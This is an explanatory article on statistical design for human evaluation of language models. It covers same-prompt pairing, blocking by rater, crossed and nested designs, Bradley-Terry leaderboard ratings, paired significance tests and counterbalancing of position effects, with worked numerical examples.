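# Matched-pair and blocked designs in human evaluation of language models

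## How people judge language models, and what makes their judgments vary

Human evaluation of a language model means that people read what the model writes and record how good they find it. These people, usually called raters, may be paid crowdworkers, specialists such as translators, or ordinary users. Developers and researchers depend on human evaluation for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a letter, summarizing a text or giving advice. Arena (2026), a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text ranking by 22 November 2026.

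People's judgments of a language model depend partly on the prompts (the requests that the model answers), on who reads the answers and on the order in which the answers appear. Experimental design, the part of statistics that deals with planning a comparison before collecting data, offers several ways to keep these factors from distorting the result.

### One task, two formats

In an invented example, two models receive the prompt "My landlord is keeping my £600 deposit because of a scratch on the kitchen floor. Write a short letter asking for it back." Model A writes four polite sentences that name the sum, describe the scratch as ordinary wear and ask for payment within fourteen days. Model B writes a full page that cites tenancy law, threatens court action and once misstates the sum as £6,000.

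In one-at-a-time rating, a rater sees A's letter alone and scores it, say from 1 to 5. B's letter comes up later or goes to somebody else. The organisers then compare the models' average scores. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, used this format among others. Crowdworkers chatted with a single bot and at the end scored it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how human it sounded. A more laborious version replaces the overall score with a list of errors. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity, which determine a penalty score. Under such a scheme, the £6,000 would add a heavy penalty to model B's score.

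In side-by-side comparison, the rater sees both letters together and says which is better. Song and colleagues gave raters five options, from "much better" on one side through "about the same" to "much better" on the other. On Arena, the visitor writes a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the platform collects votes instead of scores because it is hard to get so many users to apply the same grading standard.

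A vote between two responses shows which one the judge preferred, but not whether either was good. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of models, so ten models form 45 pairs. Song and colleagues considered it impractical to compare every pair and picked five model pairs for each language pair they studied.

### Why two verdicts differ

Suppose A's letter scores 4 and B's scores 3. The gap may reflect the models, but six other things could have produced it.

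Prompt difficulty is the most obvious source of variation. If model A wrote the deposit letter and model B wrote a sonnet about tenancy law, B may have scored lower because the sonnet was harder to write. Raters also differ in severity. Some give fives freely, and others almost never do. In a study by Song and colleagues, one of eight Chinese-to-English translators marked so many more errors than the others that the researchers excluded every segment that translator had rated, which left 220 of 377. Smith and colleagues add that the pool of raters can change over time, which makes last year's scores a poor baseline for this year's model.

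A hard prompt or a harsh rater lowers every model's scores, but the difference between two models can also change with the rater or the prompt. Statisticians call such changes interactions. A rater who likes brevity will favour the terser of two models on almost any prompt, while one who likes thoroughness will favour the other. To account for these differences in taste, *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) computes a separate ranking of models for each user. Models also have strengths on particular kinds of prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, in its "High" setting, stood tenth in Arena's overall text ranking of 22 November 2026 but fifth in that day's ranking for software and IT prompts.

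Judgments also vary because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. On another attempt, model B might have got the sum right. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, therefore sends the same prompt many times and treats the spread among the responses as a separate source of variation. Finally, a rater can be inconsistent, giving the same letter a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday.

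Researchers often report how well two raters agree, but agreement reflects only one of these sources of variation. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) shows this in essay marking. Estimated reliability was notably lower when the calculation treated both tasks and raters as samples from many possible ones than when it used agreement between two raters on a single essay task. Similarly, agreement between two people about the deposit letter is little evidence of how A and B would fare on other requests.

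### Variance and bias

Variance is how much a result moves up or down by chance when the evaluation is repeated with fresh prompts and raters. It averages out as data accumulate. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of Arena's rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 on 3 August at 1,509 points, plus or minus 6, from 17,799 votes. On 7 September it listed the model at 1,507, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes, so about 50% more votes had narrowed the margin by one point.

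Bias shifts judgments in the same direction every time, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. If A's letter always appears on the left and raters slightly favour whatever they read first, A has the same advantage in the millionth vote as in the tenth, and the margin of error shrinks without revealing it. This is a position effect, a shift in judgment caused by where a response appears. A sequence effect is a related shift caused by what the rater saw or did just before. Smith and colleagues mention one case, in which the first model a rater sees affects the scores of later ones.

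Whether a source of error produces variance or bias often depends on how the organisers assign the ratings. Differences in rater severity add only variance if lenient and harsh raters are assigned to A and B at random, but they bias the comparison in A's favour if the lenient rater gets all of A's letters.

### Darwin's maize

The classic example of how to deal with this is Charles Darwin's test of whether maize from crossed seed grows taller than maize from self-fertilised seed. In 1876 he published the heights of fifteen pairs of plants. The two plants in each pair had germinated at the same time and stood in the same pot. Fisher used these figures in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) to explain what pairing achieves. Soil, light and air differ from pot to pot, but the two plants in one pot largely share them, so subtracting one height from the other removes the pot's effect from the comparison.

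Thirteen of the fifteen differences favoured the crossed plants, and the average of all fifteen was about 2.6 inches in their favour. Fisher divided this average by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in such an average, and got 2.148. Chance alone would give a value beyond 2.145, in either direction, in 5 per cent of trials, so the result only just passed the customary 5 per cent test.

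Fisher drew a rule from this that also applies to language models: "Uniformity is only requisite between the objects whose response is to be contrasted." The pots may differ greatly from one another. Likewise, as long as both models answer each prompt, an evaluator can mix deposit letters, sonnets and tax questions to gain breadth without losing precision.

The one flaw Fisher found in Darwin's procedure was that Darwin had not randomised. If a single coin toss had put all the crossed plants on the west side of their pots and all the self-fertilised ones on the east, a draught or the afternoon sun could have favoured the crossed plants in every pot. That advantage would have looked like an effect of crossing, and the scatter among the fifteen differences would not have revealed the error, because every difference would have contained it. A separate toss for each pot makes the unknown advantage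 as likely to help one kind of plant as the other. The same argument applies to a voting page, with the left-hand response in place of the west side.

### Four devices and their targets

Same-prompt pairing means comparing models only on their responses to identical prompts. This controls for differences in prompt difficulty, just as the shared pot controlled for differences in soil.

Blocking extends the idea beyond pairs. Lecture notes from Lancaster University define a block as a group of experimental units that should give relatively similar results, and recommend making the comparisons of interest within a block. In human evaluation, the most useful block is a person. Blocking by rater means having each rater judge all the competing models, to control for rater severity. If a rater is equally harsh on every model, the harshness cancels out in the difference between the scores for A and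 B.

A side-by-side comparison holds both the rater and the prompt constant, since one person judges two answers to the same prompt. One-at-a-time rating holds neither constant unless the organisers arrange it. Song and colleagues did so by giving every system's translation of a document to the same three translators. This arrangement is called pseudo-side-by-side: responses still appear singly, but the same rater scores every model's response to a given prompt. The rater's patience limits how many models can be compared this way. Fisher knew a similar limit from animal experiments, where the size of a litter caps the number of treatments an experimenter can compare within it.

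Neither technique removes the interactions between rater and model or between prompt and model. A rater who likes brevity still prefers A's shorter letter when shown both, and a model that is good at letters keeps its advantage when both models write one. Only a broader sample of raters and prompts reduces the effect of these interactions. Similarly, only repetition reduces the error from an unusually good response or an inconsistent rater.

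Randomisation means letting chance decide who judges what and which response appears where. It turns biases, including those nobody thought of, into variance, which more data can reduce. Smith and colleagues randomised the order of the two responses each time a rater chose between them.

Counterbalancing sets positions in advance so that each model appears equally often in each one. It mainly addresses the position effect, though more elaborate schemes also address sequence effects. Its advantage over assigning positions by coin toss is largest in small studies. With ten tosses, there is about a one in six chance that model A appears on the left seven or more times, whereas a counterbalanced plan puts it there exactly five times.

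### Thurstone's scale without scores

The case for asking people to compare has a separate origin in psychology. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the observation that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions may reach different verdicts. Thurstone concluded that the excellence an observer perceives in a specimen varies around a most common value. When the spreads of two specimens overlap, the worse one sometimes wins, and the share of wins indicates how far apart the specimens are. An even split indicates no distance between them, while nine wins in ten indicate a considerable one. Judgments of "better" and "worse" are therefore enough to place specimens on a scale without anyone scoring them.

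Thurstone also described two effects of showing specimens together. An observer in a generous mood thinks better of both, so the mood cancels out when the two are compared. Contrast exaggerates the difference between them, because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. He thought contrast would probably be slight for complicated material such as handwriting or children's drawings, but said that this still needed an experiment.

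Another assumption matters more for language models. Thurstone wanted to pool many people's judgments as if they came from one person, and thought this was safe as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the items being judged. Raters who disagree about brevity are split in this way.

### From votes to a leaderboard

Public leaderboards turn votes into rankings with a close relative of Thurstone's method, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes it as the common way to model such votes. Each language model $i$ gets a single strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is

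$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences in strength matter, and the formula can predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 60 per cent of votes, the odds are 3 to 2. If B beats C at the same odds, the formula multiplies the two, giving 9 to 4, and predicts that A will beat C about 69 per cent of the time.

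Arena publishes the strengths in the range familiar from chess ratings, a change that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls purely cosmetic (LMArena is the company's earlier name). On the chess scale, with ratings $R$, the formula reads

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

On 22 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520. With a gap of 7 points, the leader should win 51 votes in 100. Against the fifteenth model, at 1,493, it should win 55. These margins are so small that a bias of one or two percentage points is enough to change the order at the top. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win about 22 votes in 100 against the leader. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), where people chose between responses to marketing briefs, the fitted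 statistical model predicted that the best language model would win only about 61 per cent of votes against the worst.

The basic formula has no term for the side a response appeared on, and because it gives each model a single strength, it cannot represent interactions. The published ranking averages over whichever prompts and voters the site happened to attract.

A model's rating can also depend on the order and number of its matches. The platform first used Elo ratings, the chess system. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announces the change to Bradley-Terry, explains that standard Elo gives recent games more weight because it assumes that a player's form changes. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a test of rankings against held-back votes, which found Bradley-Terry accurate only when every model had a similar number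 of comparisons. With uneven numbers, a newcomer could look stronger than it was. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the ranking code that the company later released, which gives extra weight to votes on models with few matches. This addresses unequal treatment in the fit, but a newcomer's rating still has a wider margin of error because it rests on fewer votes.

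## Theory: how much variance pairing and blocking remove

The margin of error in a comparison depends on the study's design as well as the number of ratings. Two studies that each collect 200 ratings per model can differ more than fourfold in precision, depending on whether the models share prompts and raters.

### The variance of a difference

Suppose two models, A and B, each receive a score on a prompt. Let $a$ be the amount by which A's score lies above or below A's average, and $b$ the same for B. The gap between the two scores then lies above or below the average gap by $a-b$, and

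$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$$

Variance is the average of such squares over many prompts. The average of $a^2$ is the variance of A's scores, and the average of $b^2$ is the variance of B's. The average of $ab$ is their covariance, which is positive when the two models tend to do well on the same prompts. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

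If the models answer different prompts, A's scores are unrelated to B's, so the covariance is zero and the variances add. If they answer the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both scores, so the covariance is positive and the formula subtracts it twice.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation $\rho$, which lies between −1 and 1. When both models' scores have the same variance $V$, the covariance is $\rho V$ and the formula becomes

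$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = 2V(1-\rho)$$

Without pairing, the variance would be $2V$, so pairing multiplies it by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, which has the same effect as doubling the number of ratings. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only 29 per cent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this to automated tests of language models. The advice is to subtract the two models' scores question by question and compute the standard error from the differences $d_i$:

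$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Miller calls the variance reduction from pairing "free" because it needs no extra data when both models have answered the same questions. But the analyst has to work with the per-question differences in score. Someone who knows only the two averages and their standard errors must treat the averages as uncorrelated, and usually gets too wide a margin of error. Miller therefore asks authors to publish the correlation between models' scores too.

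In Miller's planning example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5. An evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points at the usual 5 per cent level. The formulas require about 1,454 questions without pairing and 727 with it. (Miller gives 969 for the paired case, through a slip: the example takes a third off the variance where the formula takes off half.)

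A correlation of 0.5 is also realistic for automated tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of one model's own score. Since $2V(1-\rho)=V$ only when $\rho$ is 0.5, the typical correlation must be about that. One of the tests, HumanEval, consists of 164 programming problems marked by a program rather than a person. When accuracy is around 50 per cent, one model must lead another by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level without pairing, and by 8 points with it.

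Wang also concludes that leaderboard comparisons are much less noisy between similar models than between dissimilar ones, because similar models' scores rise and fall together. A single margin of error beside each model's name, as on Arena, cannot show this.

### What a single rating contains

Automated tests have no raters. To see what raters add, write the rating that rater $r$ gives to model $m$'s response to prompt $p$ as a sum:

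$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + M_m + P_p + R_r + (PR)_{pr} + (PM)_{pm} + (RM)_{rm} + E_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $M_m$ is the model's true advantage or disadvantage, which the study is designed to measure. $P_p$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $R_r$ is the leniency of the rater. The three terms in brackets are interactions. $(PR)_{pr}$ is a rater's reaction to a prompt regardless of which model answers it. For example, a landlord might mark down every letter that asks for a deposit back. $(PM)_{pm}$ is a model's particular strength or weakness on a prompt, and $(RM)_{rm}$ is a rater's taste for one model's style. The residual $E_{mpr}$ covers everything else, including the rater's inconsistency and random variation in the model's responses to the same prompt.

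If the same rater judges both models on the same prompt, subtracting one rating from the other leaves

$$(M_A-M_B) + [(PM)_{pA}-(PM)_{pB}] + [(RM)_{rA}-(RM)_{rB}] + [E_{Apr}-E_{Bpr}]$$

Prompt difficulty, rater leniency and the landlord's grudge have all gone. If two different raters judge the two responses, only prompt difficulty disappears.

The table gives hypothetical variances for these terms on a five-point scale. Each model receives 200 ratings. Each rating comes from a different rater, except in the last column, where each rater gives one pair of ratings.

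| Source of variation | Variance | Nothing shared | Same prompts | Same prompts and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.40 | stays | cancels | cancels |
| Rater | 0.30 | stays | stays | cancels |
| Prompt-by-rater | 0.10 | stays | stays | cancels |
| Prompt-by-model | 0.20 | stays | stays | stays |
| Rater-by-model | 0.05 | stays | stays | stays |
| Residual | 0.45 | stays | stays | stays |
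| **Sum of what stays** | | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| **Standard error of the difference** | | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

Each standard error is the square root of twice the sum divided by 200, with the doubling because both models contribute variance. In the earlier formula, the correlation is 0.40/1.50, or 0.27, when the models share prompts, and 0.80/1.50, or 0.53, when they share raters as well.

Suppose model A is truly better by 0.2 points. If the models share no prompts or raters, the lead in a typical study is 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. With shared prompts and raters, the same lead is 2.4 standard errors. Matching that precision without sharing would take about 429 ratings per model instead of 200.

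To avoid sequence effects between two answers to the same prompt, organisers can have one rater judge model A on the deposit letter and model B on a sonnet, while another judges B on the letter and A on the sonnet. Every prompt and every rater still counts once for each model, so prompt difficulty and rater leniency cancel. Only the prompt-by-rater term no longer cancels, which raises the standard error from 0.084 to 0.089.

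### The limit set by the number of raters

Two hundred fresh raters are a luxury. Suppose instead that five people do all the work, each judging both models on 40 prompts of their own. The total is still 200 ratings per model. With $n$ prompts and $k$ raters, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2(\sigma^2_{PM}+\sigma^2_{E})}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{RM}}{k}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the term in its subscript. The first part is 2 × 0.65/200, or 0.0065. The second is 2 × 0.05/5, or 0.0200. Together they give a standard error of 0.163, almost twice the 0.084 of the study with fresh raters.

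The smallest variance in the table now contributes the most to the standard error, because the study averages it over five people instead of 200. More prompts shrink only the first part of the formula, so even an unlimited number could not bring the standard error below 0.141, the square root of the second part. If three of the five people happen to like brevity, another thousand letters will only give a more precise estimate of what these five prefer. Doubling the prompts to 400, which also doubles the number of ratings, lowers the standard error from 0.163 to 0.152. Splitting the original 200 prompts among ten raters would lower it to 0.128 without adding any ratings.

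The comparison is much less precise if each model has its own five raters and its own prompts. The difference in leniency between the two groups no longer cancels, and it adds 2 × 0.30/5 to the variance. The standard error becomes 0.389, about twice A's true lead of 0.2 points, so the lead is very hard to detect. With so few raters, sharing raters reduces the standard error far more than sharing prompts does. Giving both groups the same prompts lowers it only to 0.384, while having the same five people judge both models on different prompts lowers it to 0.177.

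This limit applies when the organisers want to know what people in general would prefer. A publisher choosing a model for its five in-house editors only needs to know what those five prefer, so only the first part of the formula counts as error.

### Crossed and nested designs

Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades, because their experiments often ask a sample of people to react to a sample of words or faces. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) gives the precision of the possible designs, and its results carry over if prompts replace the faces and the competing models replace the experimental conditions.

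They advise having each person and each item appear under both conditions whenever there is a choice. In human evaluation this means blocking by rater and same-prompt pairing. If only one is feasible, they generally recommend sharing whichever varies more, raters or prompts. In the five-rater example, however, sharing the raters is much more useful although prompts vary more. This is because the benefit depends on the variance divided by the number of raters or prompts in the sample.

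In a crossed design, several raters judge the same prompts, while in a nested design each rater has a separate set. Judd and colleagues show that the nested design always has more power if each rater gives the same number of responses, though researchers often assume the opposite. Thirty raters who give 15 responses each cover 450 prompts in a nested design and 15 if they all judge the same ones.

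Giving each rater different prompts reduces the standard error because it averages the prompt-by-model term over more prompts. A second rating of the same two responses helps to settle which response is better, but not how the models would compare on other prompts. With the variances from the table, 50 raters who each judge both models on the same four prompts give a standard error of 0.326. If each rater has four different prompts, the standard error falls to 0.092 with the same number of ratings. With five raters and 40 prompts each, it falls only from 0.186 to 0.163, because 40 prompts are already a fair sample and the small number of raters is the main limit on precision.

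In a crossed design, therefore, adding only raters or only prompts raises the chance of detecting a real difference only up to a limit. If the prompts are few and fixed, that limit can be well below certainty, however many raters are added. Judd and colleagues think that many researchers overlook this. They cite a meta-analysis of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. In a nested design, the limit applies only to adding prompts per rater. Each new rater brings new prompts, so recruiting more raters enlarges both samples.

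Nesting has drawbacks too, since it needs many prompts and doesn't show whether two raters would agree about the same response. A compromise is to divide the study into blocks. In the example with thirty people, three groups of ten could each judge a different set of 15 items, for 45 in all. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, used blocks of this kind to compare automatic summaries. They split 100 documents into 20 sets of five, and three raters judged every system's summaries of the documents in each set. No rater worked on more than one set.

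Some overlap is also necessary to estimate the variances. In a study of facial attractiveness that Judd and colleagues cite, 31 people judged 60 faces. Differences between judges accounted for 15 per cent of the variance, differences between faces for 26 per cent, and particular judges' reactions to particular faces for 33 per cent. The rest was error. A nested study could not have separated these parts.

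In educational testing, this method is called generalizability theory. Researchers estimate the variance that each source contributes to a single score, then calculate how reliable an average over any planned number of raters and tasks would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* reports that with a single human rater, a test would need at least four prompts of each type to reach its target reliability. An evaluator of language models could do the same with a small crossed pilot, then use a nested design for the main study.

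### Clustered errors

The analysis of a study with five raters must also account for who gave each rating. Each rater contributes 40 of the 200 differences between A and B, so the differences are not independent. A rater who likes brevity, for example, shifts all 40 in the same direction. The ordinary formula assumes independence and gives a standard error of about 0.083, when the true figure is 0.163.

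Miller describes the standard remedy for a similar problem, reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Clustered standard errors add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If $d_{ic}$ is the difference on question $i$ in group $c$, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

When the deviations in a group are unrelated, they mostly cancel in the inner sum, and the formula gives about the same standard error as before. When they tend to have the same sign, the sum and the standard error both grow. For single-model scores on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points against an ordinary one of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10 per cent larger than the ordinary one.

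In human evaluation, the rater can replace the passage as the grouping unit. But the formula needs a good number of groups, and five is too few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. With five raters, it is safer to average each rater's 40 differences and analyse the five averages.

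If prompts repeat as well as raters, both create clusters. A mixed-effects model can account for both. It is a regression that treats raters and prompts as random samples from larger populations, estimates how much each varies, and computes the standard error accordingly. The model has to match the design. Judd and colleagues warn that some published analyses treat crossed items as if they were nested within people, which ignores the variation among items and makes chance differences look real.

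### Tests for matched pairs

Three classic tests apply to paired data, depending on the form of the verdict.

The paired t-test, which Fisher applied to Darwin's maize, is for numerical scores. The scores can have any distribution, but the differences within pairs should be roughly normally distributed, or there should be enough pairs that the average difference is.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the size of each difference with its rank. Suppose A leads by 4, 3 and 2 points on three prompts and B leads by 1 point on a fourth. The differences have ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, so A's rank sum is 9 and B's is 1. If the models were equally good, each rank would be as likely to go to A as to B, and all 16 possible outcomes would be equally likely. Four of them are at least this lopsided in one direction or the other, so the probability of such a result is 25 per cent. Because the test uses ranks,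 one extreme rating has limited influence. Steen and Markert mention that Rankel and colleagues proposed this test for comparing summarizers in 2011.

McNemar's test is for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a letter is good enough to send. Each prompt falls into one of four groups: both models' letters are acceptable, neither is, only A's is, or only B's is. Call the last two counts $b$ and $c$. These are the discordant pairs, and the test statistic uses nothing else:

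$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Prompts on which both models succeed or both fail show how easy the prompts are, but not which model is better, because they add the same amount to both models' totals. Suppose that, out of $n$ prompts, both models succeed on 300, only A succeeds on $b$, and only B succeeds on $c$. A's success rate is $(300+b)/n$ and B's is $(300+c)/n$, so the 300 cancels and the difference is $(b-c)/n$. As *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* explains, if the models are equally good, each discordant pair is as likely to favour one as the other, so the split between $b$ and $c$ follows the same distribution as a series of fair coin tosses. McNemar's test checks for a departure from this even split, and a value of its statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

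The effect size still depends on the number of agreements. A 30 to 20 split among the disagreements is equally strong evidence of a difference whether the study had 100 prompts or 10,000, but the gap in success rates is ten percentage points with 100 prompts and a tenth of a point with 10,000.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) shows how this affects planning. Suppose a test has 500 items, and the better of two models wins on 6 per cent of them, loses on 4 per cent and ties on the rest. The expected split is 30 to 20, which gives a statistic of 2.0, and the study has only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. With 2,000 items, the expected split is 120 to 80, the statistic is 8.0, and the chance is nearly 80 per cent. But 500 items are also enough if the models disagree on only 2.5 per cent of them and the lead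 is still two points. The expected split is then about 11 to 1, and the statistic is again 8.0, because fewer disagreements mean a higher correlation and less noise around the same lead.

When there are few discordant pairs, analysts can compute the probability of the split exactly instead of using the 3.84 threshold. This exact test tends to be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split.

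Side-by-side votes can be analyzed the same way if the analyst sets ties aside. Sixty votes for A and 40 for B give a statistic of 400/100, or 4.0, which is just above the significance threshold. All three tests are valid only if the pairs are independent. Simulations by Steen and Markert confirm that the tests produce too many false positives when each rater supplies many pairs.

### When pairing gains little

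Pairing on prompts helps only if a prompt that is hard for one model is also hard for the other. Card and colleagues estimated how much prompt difficulty was shared between models in six sets of human ratings of text generators from around 2019 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of a prompt shared by all models had a standard deviation between 0 and 0.07, while the effect specific to a prompt and a model had a standard deviation mostly between 0.10 and 0.19. In such data, pairing on prompts removes very little variance, so the gain has to come from using the same raters for both models. Those systems were far weaker and more erratic than current ones, so the proportions may have changed.

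The correlation can even be negative. If some prompts call for short answers and others for long ones, a terse model will do well where a verbose one does badly. Bowyer and colleagues note that pairing then increases the variance, but they expect positive correlations in most tests of language models.

Randomness in the responses also limits the correlation, because two models sample their words independently even on the same prompt. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong and question difficulty is evenly spread, so two thirds of the variance in a model's score comes from chance in the answer and one third from the question. Even if each question were exactly as hard for one model as for the other, their scores would correlate at only one third, and pairing could remove no more than a third of the variance.

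Averaging each model's scores over several answers to every question reduces the remaining variance. Wang estimates that averaging many answers on HumanEval lowers the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. A program can mark the extra answers at almost no cost, but in human evaluation each one needs another rating. Unless prompts are scarce, it is better to rate a response to a new prompt than another response to the same prompt, because new prompts reduce both the variance from sampling responses and the prompt-by-model variance.

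In very small studies, pairing noticeably raises the threshold a lead must pass, because it leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. A paired comparison of $n$ pairs has $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and an unpaired one has $2n-2$. For Darwin's fifteen pairs, the threshold is 2.145 standard errors with pairing and 2.048 without. Pairing narrows the margin of error only if it reduces the variance enough to offset the higher threshold, which for fifteen pairs requires a correlation above about 0.09. For five pairs, the thresholds are 2.776 and 2.306, and the correlation has to exceed 0.31. For 200 pairs, the loss is negligible.

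In the five-rater study, where each rater's averages for the two models form a pair, the correlation is about 0.83, so blocking gains much more precision than it loses through fewer degrees of freedom. The margin of error is still wide. Five pairs leave four degrees of freedom, so the 95% margin is 2.776 times the standard error of 0.163, or ±0.45 points, compared with ±0.32 using the usual multiplier of 1.96.

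Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in paired right-or-wrong scores. In their simulations of tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, the usual intervals for the difference were much too narrow in the smaller tests. A Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers came closest to the nominal coverage. They consider a simpler Bayesian calculation that ignores the pairing a reasonable substitute when the full method is too laborious.

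## Theory: what counterbalancing can and cannot correct

Pairing and blocking don't remove position effects, because one answer still has to come first. Counterbalancing gives each model the favoured position equally often. It fully corrects for these effects only if position helps both models by the same amount and the raters are still judging the responses.

### How balance cancels the advantage

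Suppose that raters comparing the two deposit letters would choose model A's in a share $w$ of cases if position had no influence. Position raises A's win rate to $w+d$ when its letter is on the left and lowers it to $w-d$ when it is on the right. If half the comparisons use each order, A's overall win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w+d)+\tfrac{1}{2}(w-d)=w$$

With $w=0.55$ and $d=0.10$, A wins 65 per cent of votes when shown on the left and 45 per cent when shown on the right. An organiser who always put A on the same side would report a clear win or a loss, depending on the side. Showing A on each side for half of the votes gives 55 per cent, and the organiser doesn't need to know the size of $d$ or which side raters favour.

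The same argument applies when a rater scores responses one at a time. If the first response gets a bonus and each model comes first for half the raters, both models' averages rise by half the bonus, so the difference between them is unaffected.

Survey researchers also rely on counterbalancing. In a 2026 study, people chose between pairs of policy proposals, and they picked the first-listed one in 55.8 per cent of 128,151 choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that this doesn't affect its estimates, because each feature of the proposals was balanced across the two positions. That is correct if position adds a fixed amount to the win rate, but the 55.8 per cent could have other explanations.

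### Coin flips and exact balance

A public website can toss a coin for the order of each comparison, while a planned study can fix equal halves in advance. Both methods give $w$ on average, but the results scatter differently. With coin flips, A has a chance of $w$ of winning any one vote, so the variance of its win rate over $n$ votes is

$$\frac{w(1-w)}{n}$$

With exact balance, A's chance is $w+d$ in half the votes and $w-d$ in the other half. The variance of a single vote is $p(1-p)$ for a chance $p$, and averaging this over the two halves gives

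$$\frac{w(1-w)-d^2}{n}$$

The additional $d^2/n$ under coin flips comes from uneven splits. In 100 tosses, A might land on the left 60 times. If the models are equally good and $d$ is 0.10, A will on average get 60 per cent of those 60 votes and 40 per cent of the other 40, for a total of 52 and a small lead due entirely to the uneven split.

For two equally good models, exact balance lowers the variance by 4 per cent when $d$ is 0.10 and by 41 per cent when $d$ is 0.32, where the left-hand response wins 82 per cent of the time. A first-place share of 55.8 per cent corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.058 and a reduction of only 1.4 per cent. With effects of that size, assigning positions by coin flip is nearly as good as exact balance unless the study is very small.

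An organiser who assigned positions by coin toss can also recover most of the loss afterwards by computing A's win rate separately for each position and averaging the two rates with equal weight. In the example with 60 votes from the left, the rates would be around 60 and 40 per cent, which average to 50. The organiser needs a record of which response appeared in which position.

Exact balance works best when it holds for every pair of models and, where possible, for every rater. Prompts should still be assigned to orders at random. If the order alternates, A is on the left for every odd-numbered prompt, which could coincide with a pattern in the prompt list.

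### Votes that follow position alone

Some votes may not depend on the responses at all. A tired rater, for example, might click on the left every time. If a share $s$ of votes follows position alone, a balanced study gives each model half of them, and a true win rate of $w$ appears as

$$(1-s)\,w+\frac{s}{2}$$

If 20 per cent of votes follow position ($s=0.2$), a true win rate of 60 per cent for A becomes 58 per cent, and A's lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to eight. The number of votes needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of that lead, so the study needs about 1.6 times as many votes as it would if none followed position. If half of all votes followed position, it would need about four times as many.

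A balanced study of one pair of models can't distinguish this dilution from a fixed bonus. If 20 per cent of votes always go to the left and A truly wins 60 per cent of the rest, A wins 68 per cent of votes when shown on the left and 48 per cent when shown on the right. A true win rate of 58 per cent with a $d$ of 0.10 produces the same two figures. Likewise, the 55.8 per cent in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* could mean that 11.6 per cent of answers went to the first proposal regardless of its content. In that case, the estimated effects of the proposals' features would be 11.6 per cent too small, despite the balance.

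An even split between left and right choices does not prove that raters read the responses. Raters who always click left may offset others who always click right, and both groups shrink the measured difference between the models.

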